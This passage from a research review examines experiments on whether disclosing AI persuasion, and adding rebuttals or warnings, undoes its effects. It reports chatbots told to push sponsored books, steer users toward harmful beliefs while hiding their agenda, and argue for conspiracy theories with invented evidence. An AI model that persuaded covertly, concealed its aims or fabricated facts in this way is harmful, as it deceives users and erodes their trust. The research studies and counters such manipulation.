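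People may also be reluctant to give up what an AI wrote for them, even when they object to it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 2,939 people to write about politics with and without AI. Readers thought writers were more opinionated, competent and privileged when they had used AI. The writers disliked many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. Preferring the AI's wording is different from adopting a political belief, but anyone who keeps the text also has a reminder of the AI's arguments.

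### Giving up a sponsored book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people do after a late disclosure. In early 2026 they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one title to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The experimenters had secretly selected a random fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading models, which either only listed the sponsored book first or tried to persuade them to choose it.

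Of the people who used the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce, compared with 61.2% of those who used the persuading chatbot. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias.

Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. The experimenters next told them what the study was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. The second decision determined what they received. The table shows how many kept their book each time, and the last column gives the net fall as a share of those who kept it at first.

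| Type of shop | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book before the reveal | Kept it after | Net fall among keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 133 of 402 | 128 | 4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 122 of 403 | 109 | 11% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 152 of 404 | 131 | 14% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with labels | 55.5% | 155 of 400 | 135 | 13% |
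| Chatbot that persuaded subtly | 40.7% | 154 of 403 | 133 | 14% |

The share of all participants choosing the book fell by about 5 percentage points with each persuading chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search page. These net figures slightly understate how many people switched, because some went from the dollar to the book. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 26 of the 152 people who had chosen the book, or about one in six, gave it up, and five who had taken the dollar switched to the book.

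Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the reveal would make no difference. They concluded that it made people value their choices less, but that most people stuck with them. Both findings are accurate, but neither measures how much of the chatbot's influence the reveal removed.

The chatbot had changed which book people chose. After the reveal, they could swap that book for a dollar, but not for the one they would have picked without the chatbot. It is also unclear whether persuasion had changed how many people kept their book. Before the reveal, the rate was 4.6 points higher with the persuading chatbot than with the search page, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing the 5.2-point fall by 4.6 gives a share undone of 1.1, nominally a complete reversal, but this ratio means very little because the 4.6-point difference is so uncertain.

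The people who still had their books when they learned about the sponsorship were also the least likely to give them up, because they had wanted them more than most. More than 60% of participants had already preferred a single dollar to their book, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average.

The contrast between the chatbot and the search page may also be less informative than it looks. The figures in the table include people who had chosen an unsponsored book, and the reveal gave them no obvious reason to return it. If only people with sponsored books reacted, the net fall was 6 for every 100 of them with the search page, 12 with the neutral chatbot, which only listed the book first, and 9 with the persuading chatbot. On that assumption, the overall fall was larger in the persuasion group mainly because more people there had a sponsored book to give up. Even without that assumption,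 the persuading chatbot's fall was only 2 points larger than the neutral chatbot's, with a margin of error of more than 3 points.

It's not clear that more people should have given up their books. The experimenters had chosen the sponsored titles at random, so sponsorship was no sign that a book was worse. A reader could resent the chatbot and still want the book. Keeping it also reveals little about whether the reader still believes what the chatbot said about it.

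Some of those claims did deserve doubt. The chatbots often made flattering statements about a book's reputation that nobody could check against the catalogue, and they occasionally invented facts. But the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. People learn from a reveal which book the chatbot was promoting, but not what was good about the four it played down, and a reader who never learned that has little reason to regret passing them over.

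The most puzzling result came from the group that saw labels. These participants knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book was labeled "Sponsored". More than half still chose one, a slightly lower share than without labels, though the difference could be due to chance. They should have learned nothing new from the later reveal, yet just as many gave up their books as in the other persuasion groups.

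Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot told them. Only 40% of this group reported any bias when asked. The debriefing also presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, so it in effect disclosed intent, while the label had disclosed only sponsorship. Van Reijmersdal's film viewers also reacted only to the notice that stated a purpose.

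Demand characteristics could also explain the fall, since some people may have wanted to show that the manipulation had not worked on them. The fall would then be the same whatever they knew before. But they would have had to give up a book they had just said they preferred to the money, so this probably does not explain every case. The labelled group also took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the group with the openly persuasive chatbot, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

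### Trust in the agency behind the message

Late disclosure most clearly affects what people think of the source. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The posts were about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Some participants saw a label on each post saying that AI had generated or edited it, some saw a label saying that no AI was used, and some saw no label. A late-disclosure group saw the posts without labels and then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose this.

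Everyone then rated the CDC on scales from 1 to 7. Trust differed by only 0.01 points between people who had seen AI labels from the start and people who had heard nothing about AI. Learning about the AI only afterwards lowered trust by 0.51 points, about a third of a standard deviation, and made the agency seem less transparent than the early labels did.

However, the late news revealed both that the agency had used AI and that it had chosen to hide this, and concealment is in itself a reason to distrust an agency. To measure the effect of lateness alone, the researchers would have needed a group that heard about the AI afterwards from the CDC itself, with no suggestion of a cover-up. Outside experiments, late disclosure and concealment usually occur together, so the combined penalty is still a realistic warning for an agency that hopes nobody will find out.

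Long and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an agency that labels its posts weakens the message, while one that hides the AI and gets caught damages itself. The labels did have a cost. People who saw them found the posts slightly less credible, by 0.18 points out of 7, and answered fewer questions about them correctly. (Long and colleagues put the loss at 17% of the information, but their statistic describes a 17% fall in the odds of a correct answer. From an average of about 6.3 right out of 8, that is roughly a quarter of a question.)

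The other half of the trade-off is less certain, because the late group never judged the posts again after learning about the AI. They rated each post's credibility and answered the questions about it right after reading it, so their ratings show only what people think of a post when they know nothing about how it was made. Learning about the AI might have made them doubt the advice on melanoma, or they might have kept believing it while thinking less of the CDC. The second reaction would resemble that of the late-disclosure readers of the water story, who thought less of the bloggers but were no more doubtful of the accusation.

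Readers of the CDC posts would have had good reason to keep believing them. The advice was sound, and the posts were in fact ordinary CDC material that, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI.

Disclosing AI use lowers readers' opinions of authors, as it does of agencies. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate a text's author before and after telling them what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited. After the disclosure, readers generally rated authors as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for personal writing, such as letters to friends, and fell less among readers who knew more about AI.

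AI had written every text and the percentages were fictitious, so readers were reacting to the number rather than to differences in quality. Each person rated four texts. The researchers explained the real purpose after the first rating, so readers knew a disclosure was coming for the other three. The texts included a campaign speech and a persuasive comment on a news article, but the researchers asked readers only about the author, not whether they agreed with the text.

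This loss of trust does not depend on finding out late. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust whether or not people had already suspected it. Up-front labels did not lower trust in the CDC, perhaps because people already had a settled opinion of the agency, whereas they knew nothing about the writers in Nakano's study except the text they read.

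### An adviser with a hidden aim

The experiment most like our voter's conversation is in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as managing their money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. Someone asking about savings, for example, might hear arguments for risky investments. After seven to ten messages, people in the control group had moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

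Minutes after the persuasive conversation, the researchers fully disclosed the chatbot's intent, revealing its manipulative tactics and its goal. Participants again rated the advice for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to act on it. On the whole, they thought worse of the advice than before. They also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start of the study, but there was no comparison group that talked to an honest chatbot, so it is impossible to say how much of that drop came from the reveal.

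But Smith and colleagues last measured participants' belief just before the reveal, so we don't know how much of the persuasion the reveal undid. They did ask whether learning the chatbot's aim had changed people's opinion of the chatbot "and/or the information it provided", but someone who had changed their mind only about the chatbot could also say yes.

The other half of the sample used the same manipulative chatbot, but from its third reply onwards the screen flagged its tactics and hidden aims. Their beliefs moved only 3.3 points. Both groups were told about the hidden aim at the end, but people who had seen the flags still rated the advice 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations lower than people who found out only then.

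Late disclosure did not fully make up for the lack of early information, even for something as easy to revise as an opinion of the advice. Timing may not be the only reason. People with the flags had seen the tactics named and explained one phrase at a time, and many had argued with the chatbot as a result, so by the end they had more evidence against it than people told only afterwards.

### What people answered after the reveal

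The table sets out what participants in each experiment learned late, and what the researchers asked them afterwards.

| Experiment | Late information | Question after the reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant was biased | Opinion on the political issue | No detectable reversal |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books had a sponsor, and that the study was about persuasion | Keep the book or take $1 | 13–14% fewer keepers after persuasion |
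| Long and colleagues | The agency had used AI and hidden it | Trust in the agency | 0.51 points lower out of 7 |
| Nakano and colleagues | How much of the text came from AI | Opinion of the author | Generally lower |
| Smith and colleagues | The chatbot's tactics and hidden aim | Opinion of the advice and of AI assistants | Generally lower |

In every experiment that measured opinions of the source or its advice, those opinions fell after the disclosure. Fewer people kept their books, but the change was modest, and opinions on political issues did not detectably change. This pattern is consistent with older research, in which readers often thought worse of a source but still believed what it had told them.

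The table doesn't show which effects are hardest to undo, because the experiments used different disclosures. The only one that measured a belief after the reveal used a disclosure that gave people comparatively little reason to change it. The experiments with more damning disclosures didn't ask about beliefs. People who learn exactly who instructed a chatbot, and to do what, might give up much of what it persuaded them to believe.

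Researchers who deceive participants usually debrief them anyway, so they could test whether the debriefing reverses persuasion by asking a random half for their belief before it and the other half after it. This would also avoid asking anyone the same question twice in a few minutes. If Smith and colleagues had split their control group of 250 this way, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reversal of about 9 points of the 15-point shift. Detecting a reversal of a quarter of the shift would have required about 670 people in each half.

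## Experiments that add an explanation or rebuttal to the disclosure

When researchers told writers that their autocomplete was biased, the writers' opinions did not detectably change. A warning like that leaves people to work out what to do about it. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who learns a claim is false can drop it, but someone who learns that an AI manipulated them has no equally obvious response. Some researchers have therefore explained to people how a belief can outlast the evidence for it, and others have rebutted the message's claims.

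### Explaining how beliefs outlast their evidence

The idea of explaining this to people goes back to *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). The experimenters gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, an unfamiliar judgment task and told each that she had done well or badly, a result they had assigned at random in advance. After they revealed this, in what they called an "outcome" debriefing, the students' impressions of their own ability largely survived, as did observers' impressions of the students' ability.

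Other students got a "process" debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed how first impressions persist. For example, a student who hears that she did well might remember that she has always been good at puzzles, and that memory still seems relevant after she learns the score was made up. This longer debriefing generally removed the mistaken self-image. Ross and colleagues claim this result for people's beliefs about themselves, which are quite different from opinions about public policy.

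Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the research to beliefs about the world. They showed people two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some to write down why that might be so. The beliefs persisted after people learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that people's own explanations helped to sustain them.

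In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert compared an explanation of this kind with a rebuttal. Participants first read a fabricated blog article claiming that companies with remote workers are more productive, then a retraction that undid only about a quarter of the article's effect. The analysis focused on 364 people whose opinions were still at least half a point from where they started on a seven-point scale. One group read half a page on how opinions persist after the evidence for them is discredited; another read half a page of genuine arguments against the article's claim, with links to sources; a third read both; and a fourth answered unrelated questions. The table shows each group's average support for the article's claim.

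| Text after the retraction | Before the article | After the article | After the retraction | At the end | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.65 | 5.26 | 5.08 | 5.07 | 0.12 |
| Explanation | 3.51 | 5.14 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 0.48 |
| Rebuttal | 3.54 | 5.23 | 5.02 | 4.03 | 0.71 |
| Both | 3.69 | 5.19 | 4.98 | 3.80 | 0.93 |

The 0.12 in the top row understates what retractions usually do, because the analysis included only people on whom the retraction had mostly failed. The differences between the rows are more trustworthy, because participants were randomly assigned to the texts they read. An explanation with no mention of remote work reversed a substantial part of the change in opinion, and it had some additional effect even on people who also read the rebuttal. But people who got both texts read twice as much, and everyone gave their final opinion within minutes.

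Adding an explanation was not always enough in an experiment on memory. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 439 students a video of a theft. Leading questions then suggested to about half of them that the thief had stolen a camera rather than a wallet, and that a woman's grey jacket was red. A typical debriefing revealed that the questions had contained misinformation. An enhanced one also explained how memory errors arise and mentioned the camera, but not the jacket. The table shows how many of the students who had accepted each false detail still accepted it about eight days later.

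| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The 18% figure is based on only about 27 people, but the contrast is large. Students who heard the full explanation of memory errors corrected the detail the experimenters had named but kept the other detail.

This fits with the success of the explanation in the remote-work experiment, because those readers already knew which article the researchers had withdrawn. Ross's students also knew that their scores were the problem. Explaining how beliefs persist seems to help people who know which of their beliefs the explanation applies to. Our voter might accept that persuaded people tend to stay persuaded and still not know which of the chatbot's four reasons for bus lanes to drop.

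How the explanation is presented also matters. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their warning system. Hardly any of them used a panel that listed every manipulative tactic so far in the conversation. A one-page summary at the end was easier to interpret.

### Explaining where a falsehood came from

Desai and Reimers tested whether a correction works better when it explains why the false claim was made. They presented the warehouse fire to 365 Americans as a series of tweets from a news outlet. One group read a plain correction of the claim about paint and gas cylinders. Other groups were also told that the claim had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and cylinders, but neither explanation worked detectably better than the plain correction or the other explanation. A second experiment,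 about a van crash, gave the same result.

Desai and Reimers had good reason to expect otherwise, because readers who don't know why a false report appeared may wonder whether the correction is more reliable than the report. But a liar's motive only explains why the report existed. Readers still don't know what caused the warehouse explosions.

The result is also weak evidence about disclosures that come without a retraction. Once readers accept that the warehouse contained no gas cylinders, whether someone lied about them has no bearing on what caused the fire. Motive matters more when the claim could still be true or false, as it could for a voter who learned that the campaign had scripted the 20% figure.

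### A rebuttal from a second AI

The most complete reversal of AI persuasion so far comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked US adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and admitted only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. A chatbot that was allowed to invent evidence then argued for or against the theory, typically for about five minutes. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and had read that the information might be inaccurate.

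Participants who had heard the case for the theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next they talked to a second AI, which had the full text of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. It rebutted the false claims one by one. The table gives the changes in belief, in points.

| | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
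|---|---|---|
| Rise after the persuasive conversation | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the disclosure and rebuttal | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 lower | 3.2 lower |

The figures do not add up exactly because the team adjusted the rises, but not the falls, for people's starting beliefs. The share undone was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second. One participant wondered whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

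No group received the written disclosure alone, so the experiments cannot show how much it contributed. Other evidence suggests that the rebuttal accounted for most of the effect. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), earlier AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the chatbot supplied factual counterevidence, but had no effect when it tried to persuade people without any. In a further experiment by Costello and colleagues, the second AI also talked to people whom the first had argued out of a theory, and their belief stayed low. If people had been rejecting whatever the first AI told them, their belief should have gone back up.

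Participants ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. This is not very surprising, because about nine in ten of the theories were false and the second AI gave participants new evidence against them. As the bus-lane calculations showed, such evidence should move a belief past where it began.

For the same reason, a share undone above 1 does not prove that the first conversation had lost all its influence. The rebuttal may have outweighed part of the earlier persuasion without removing it. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. People who were misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below, so their belief in the theory was still 6 to 10 points higher than that of people who had heard no case for it. The comparison is rough, because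 the chatbot arguing against the theory was trying to be as persuasive as possible, while the second AI only had to correct false claims.

The team measured belief immediately after the rebuttal, so it is unknown whether the correction lasts. It is also unknown whether the rebuttal would work on committed believers, since the experiments excluded them.

A rebuttal of false claims would also be less effective against a message that contains few of them. Only about a quarter of the claims made in support of the conspiracy theories were clearly false. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. When the team told the chatbot to use only truthful arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, often by leaving out context. A rebuttal has to supply the missing evidence to counter a message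 like that, or a campaign that shows only its favourable studies.

### Debriefing people who have read fake news

Researchers who show people fake news have an ethical duty to correct it afterwards, and some have tested whether their corrections work. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who saw the misinformation without a debriefing than among people who saw unrelated content, and 8.4 points higher among those who also had a standard debriefing.

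Clayton and colleagues present the debriefing as a failure because the misinformation still had a clear effect. The debriefing undid an estimated 40% of the effect, but the 5.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the debriefing might have done nothing or removed most of the effect. Standard debriefings worked more consistently on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

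The team then wrote a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check and had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research purposes. The text beside the button restated the correction, for example that there is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, the stronger debriefing improved belief accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

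That is a very large improvement, but some of it may reflect a wish to appear consistent, since someone who has just affirmed a statement would look foolish rejecting it. Clayton and colleagues ask whether participants sincerely changed their minds and whether the change would last. The same doubts apply to the conspiracy experiments, in which people also had to confirm that they had probably heard false claims.

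In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 readers of an Irish news website a week after showing them invented stories about COVID-19 and then debriefing them in detail. One story said that the programmers of a contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for misusing personal data. By then, fewer people believed or remembered the stories they had seen, and the stories' small effects on their health plans had disappeared. Participants were also less likely to accept fake stories they had not seen.

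An earlier study, *Fool me twice*, followed up 630 people six months after they had read fabricated political news. Greene and Murphy report that these people were less likely to claim to remember a fake story they had already seen than newcomers were on first seeing it. Neither study found the rebound one might expect from research on the sleeper effect.

But neither study can show how much the debriefing achieved, because neither followed people who had read the stories without being corrected. Greene and Murphy did not include such a group because they did not want to send anyone away misinformed during a pandemic. Their participants might have forgotten a brief story about an app even without the debriefing. Fewer than half of the original 4,228 returned, and those who did may have paid more attention to the debriefing than the rest.

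A detailed correction can also remove a belief without removing the memory. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which interviewers convinced some participants that they had ridden in a hot air balloon as children. After the debriefing, more than half of these participants gave up the memory, and only one still believed the ride had happened. The remaining 38% no longer believed it had happened but still seemed to remember it.

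### Fact-checks shown after a deepfake

A fake video can have a similar effect on the reputation of the person in it. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake, a video that AI had altered. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

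Most viewers found the deepfakes hard to believe, yet they thought less of the politicians after watching them. Some participants then read a fact-check that refuted the statements in the video point by point. The fact-check made the footage even less believable but did not restore viewers' opinion of the politicians. Watching the video had not changed viewers' wider political beliefs, so the fact-check had nothing to undo there.

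As Petrova describes it, the fact-check corrected the claims in the speech. A viewer can learn that a statement about immigrants is untrue and still think that Buma made it. Telling viewers directly that he never said any of this might have done more for his reputation. But many viewers already suspected that he hadn't said it, and their opinion of him fell anyway.

Pelosi and Buma had done nothing to deserve this damage, unlike an agency that hides its use of AI. The effect had largely faded within the week, so a fact-check that fails at first may leave little lasting harm. But a few days can be enough to matter in an election campaign, and voters might see the video again.

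Changing how credible a video seems is much easier than changing viewers' opinions. Marquart and colleagues attached false accusations of misinformation or disinformation to an authentic video. The accusations made the video less credible over three days, even when they came after a delay, but did not affect people's preferences on the policy it discussed.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments separates the effect of learning about a source from the effect of hearing the other side. The remote-work experiment comes closest, because it tested an explanation, a rebuttal, both, and neither. But everyone in it had already read a retraction, and it ended within minutes.

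A better experiment would have a chatbot persuade people and then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would learn who ran the chatbot and why, another would read a rebuttal of the chatbot's arguments, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. Everyone would answer the same questions that day and again several weeks later. Two more groups would have a neutral conversation instead, and one of them would also read the rebuttal. The table shows invented results for support for the bus lanes.

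| Conversation | What followed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 50 |
| Persuasive | Nothing | 60 |
| Persuasive | Disclosure | 58 |
| Persuasive | Rebuttal | 54 |
| Persuasive | Disclosure and rebuttal | 50 |
| Neutral | Rebuttal | 45 |

In this example, the disclosure alone undoes 0.2 of the persuasion and the rebuttal alone undoes 0.6. Together they undo all of it, more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps people take the rebuttal more seriously when they know that a campaign wrote the arguments.

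As the bottom row shows, the rebuttal lowers support by 5 points even among people whom nobody had persuaded, compared with 6 points among those who had talked to the chatbot. After reading it, the persuaded group is still 9 points above the unpersuaded one, so nearly all of the chatbot's effect remains and the rebuttal has mostly added a separate effect in the opposite direction. A voter might be content with that, since she ends up close to where she began. But if the rebuttal is misleading, or she forgets it, the chatbot's arguments will still influence her.

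The follow-up would show which effect lasts. The rebuttal's effect may last longer, because people who remember its arguments can keep using them after they have forgotten who ran the chatbot, whereas a disclosure gives them only one fact to connect with the conversation. The editor's note on the four-day week lost its effect within six weeks, but it did not take students through the reasoning as a second AI conversation would.

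The experiment would need about 3,100 people in each of the four main groups to detect the 2-point bonus from combining disclosure and rebuttal, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. It would need more if persuasion fades before the follow-up.

It would also mean leaving some people uncorrected for weeks, which is hard to justify if the chatbot has told them lies about vaccines. Using harmless myths would avoid that problem, but Clayton and colleagues found these easier to correct than political claims. An issue such as bus lanes might be a reasonable compromise. The chatbot could make a one-sided case from accurate evidence, and the rebuttal could supply the evidence it left out. Everyone could receive both the disclosure and the rebuttal after the final survey.

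## Experiments with AI labels and warnings shown beforehand

Researchers have often told people beforehand that an AI might persuade them, but have rarely told them afterwards that one did. The results with prior warnings still bear on late disclosure. If a message persuades people equally well when they know an AI wrote it, they evidently don't see AI authorship as a reason to discount it, so someone who finds out the next day should have little reason to revise their opinion.

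This inference assumes that timing makes no difference, but sometimes it does. Campbell and colleagues found that only a late sponsorship notice made people like a brand less, and the CDC lost trust only when people found out afterwards that it had hidden its use of AI. So the failure of an early label doesn't reliably show how a later disclosure would affect people's opinion of the source. The inference looks safer for beliefs, since telling writers about their assistant's slant, whether before or after they wrote, had no detectable effect on their political opinions.

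### Learning that an AI wrote the message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and some read nothing about the author.

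The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label and people who saw no label differed by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label could therefore have removed at most about a fifth of the persuasion. People who thought a human expert had written the message moved about one point further than those who saw the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

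The label changed what most readers believed about who wrote the message. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed it, whereas only 31% of the people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message. But the label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured some readers. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people have firm views, and wrote the messages to rely on evidence, which readers can weigh without thinking much about who supplied it.

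Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, got a similar result with conversations. They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o then argued against it. Some participants expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between participants who expected an AI and those who expected an expert.

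Some participants doubted the cover story. Of those who had expected an expert, 45% clearly referred to a human in their comments afterwards, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. But those who thought they had talked to a human did not change their minds significantly more than those who suspected an AI.

A later experiment found that a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs considerably more when it was introduced as a human than as an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. They introduced it either as an AI or as a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among people who thought they were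 talking to a human. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

If people who found out afterwards ended up only as persuaded as the AI group, the disclosure would undo 5.9 of the 13.8 points, or about 43%. That estimate is probably too high, because the team excluded 87 people who doubted they had talked to a human, and people who see through a cover story may also be harder to persuade. The team did not screen the AI group in a similar way. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they could still have been more suspicious.

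Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that they have grown warier of AI since Boissin's experiment. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. Our voter's question about bus lanes is closer to the policies that Gallegos and colleagues tested, so learning that her correspondent was an AI would probably change her mind very little.

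AI labels have clearer effects on pictures than on written arguments. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. A label saying the image was AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.18 in another. A label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. A photograph is evidence of an event because a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence, whereas learning that an AI wrote an argument for bus lanes doesn't make the argument unsound.

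### Learning what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested identity disclosure and intent disclosure in the same experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and not to reveal that goal. The researchers chose policies on which AI had persuaded people in an earlier experiment, so that there would be a persuasive effect for disclosure to reduce.

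One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI generated" card for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout it, modelled on what Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires. For the last group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions and revealed that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had been told to hide this.

| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent |
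|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Recognised that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Felt deceived, from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. The data rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points, and 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it. But nearly everyone already knew that they were dealing with AI, and 29.5% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who mistake a chatbot for a human. The results of Gallegos, Boissin and Ballot are more relevant to them.

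Disclosing intent cut the shift roughly in half, and the estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people who saw this disclosure did not remember it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who took it in. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign and favour stronger penalties for it, whereas the AI label did neither.

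Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, found that warning people of a speaker's persuasive intent made the speech less persuasive. The card in the chatbot experiment revealed much more than persuasive intent, so it is unclear whether people reacted to the goal, the instructions or the concealment.

A much vaguer warning may be enough to reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning did not say that this particular AI would do so. It reduced the change in people's views by about 48%.

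In the second experiment, another group also learned that the AI had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the fuller one by 3.5. The margin of error on that 0.3-point difference is about 3 points, so the extra detail could still have helped. But people who knew the AI might be taking sides could probably work out which side it was on after a message or two.

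In these experiments, a warning reduced the AI's influence on people's views without significantly lowering their general trust in AI. In most of the research on late disclosure, by contrast, opinions of the source fell more readily than beliefs.

### Warnings about bias

Warnings that an AI is politically biased also reduce persuasion, though by less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT argued for the view most economists share. One misconception was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.

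Before the conversation, some participants read a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a heavy warning, which also described political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the light warning and 0.86 with the heavy one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, the share who completely changed their minds fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the heavy one.

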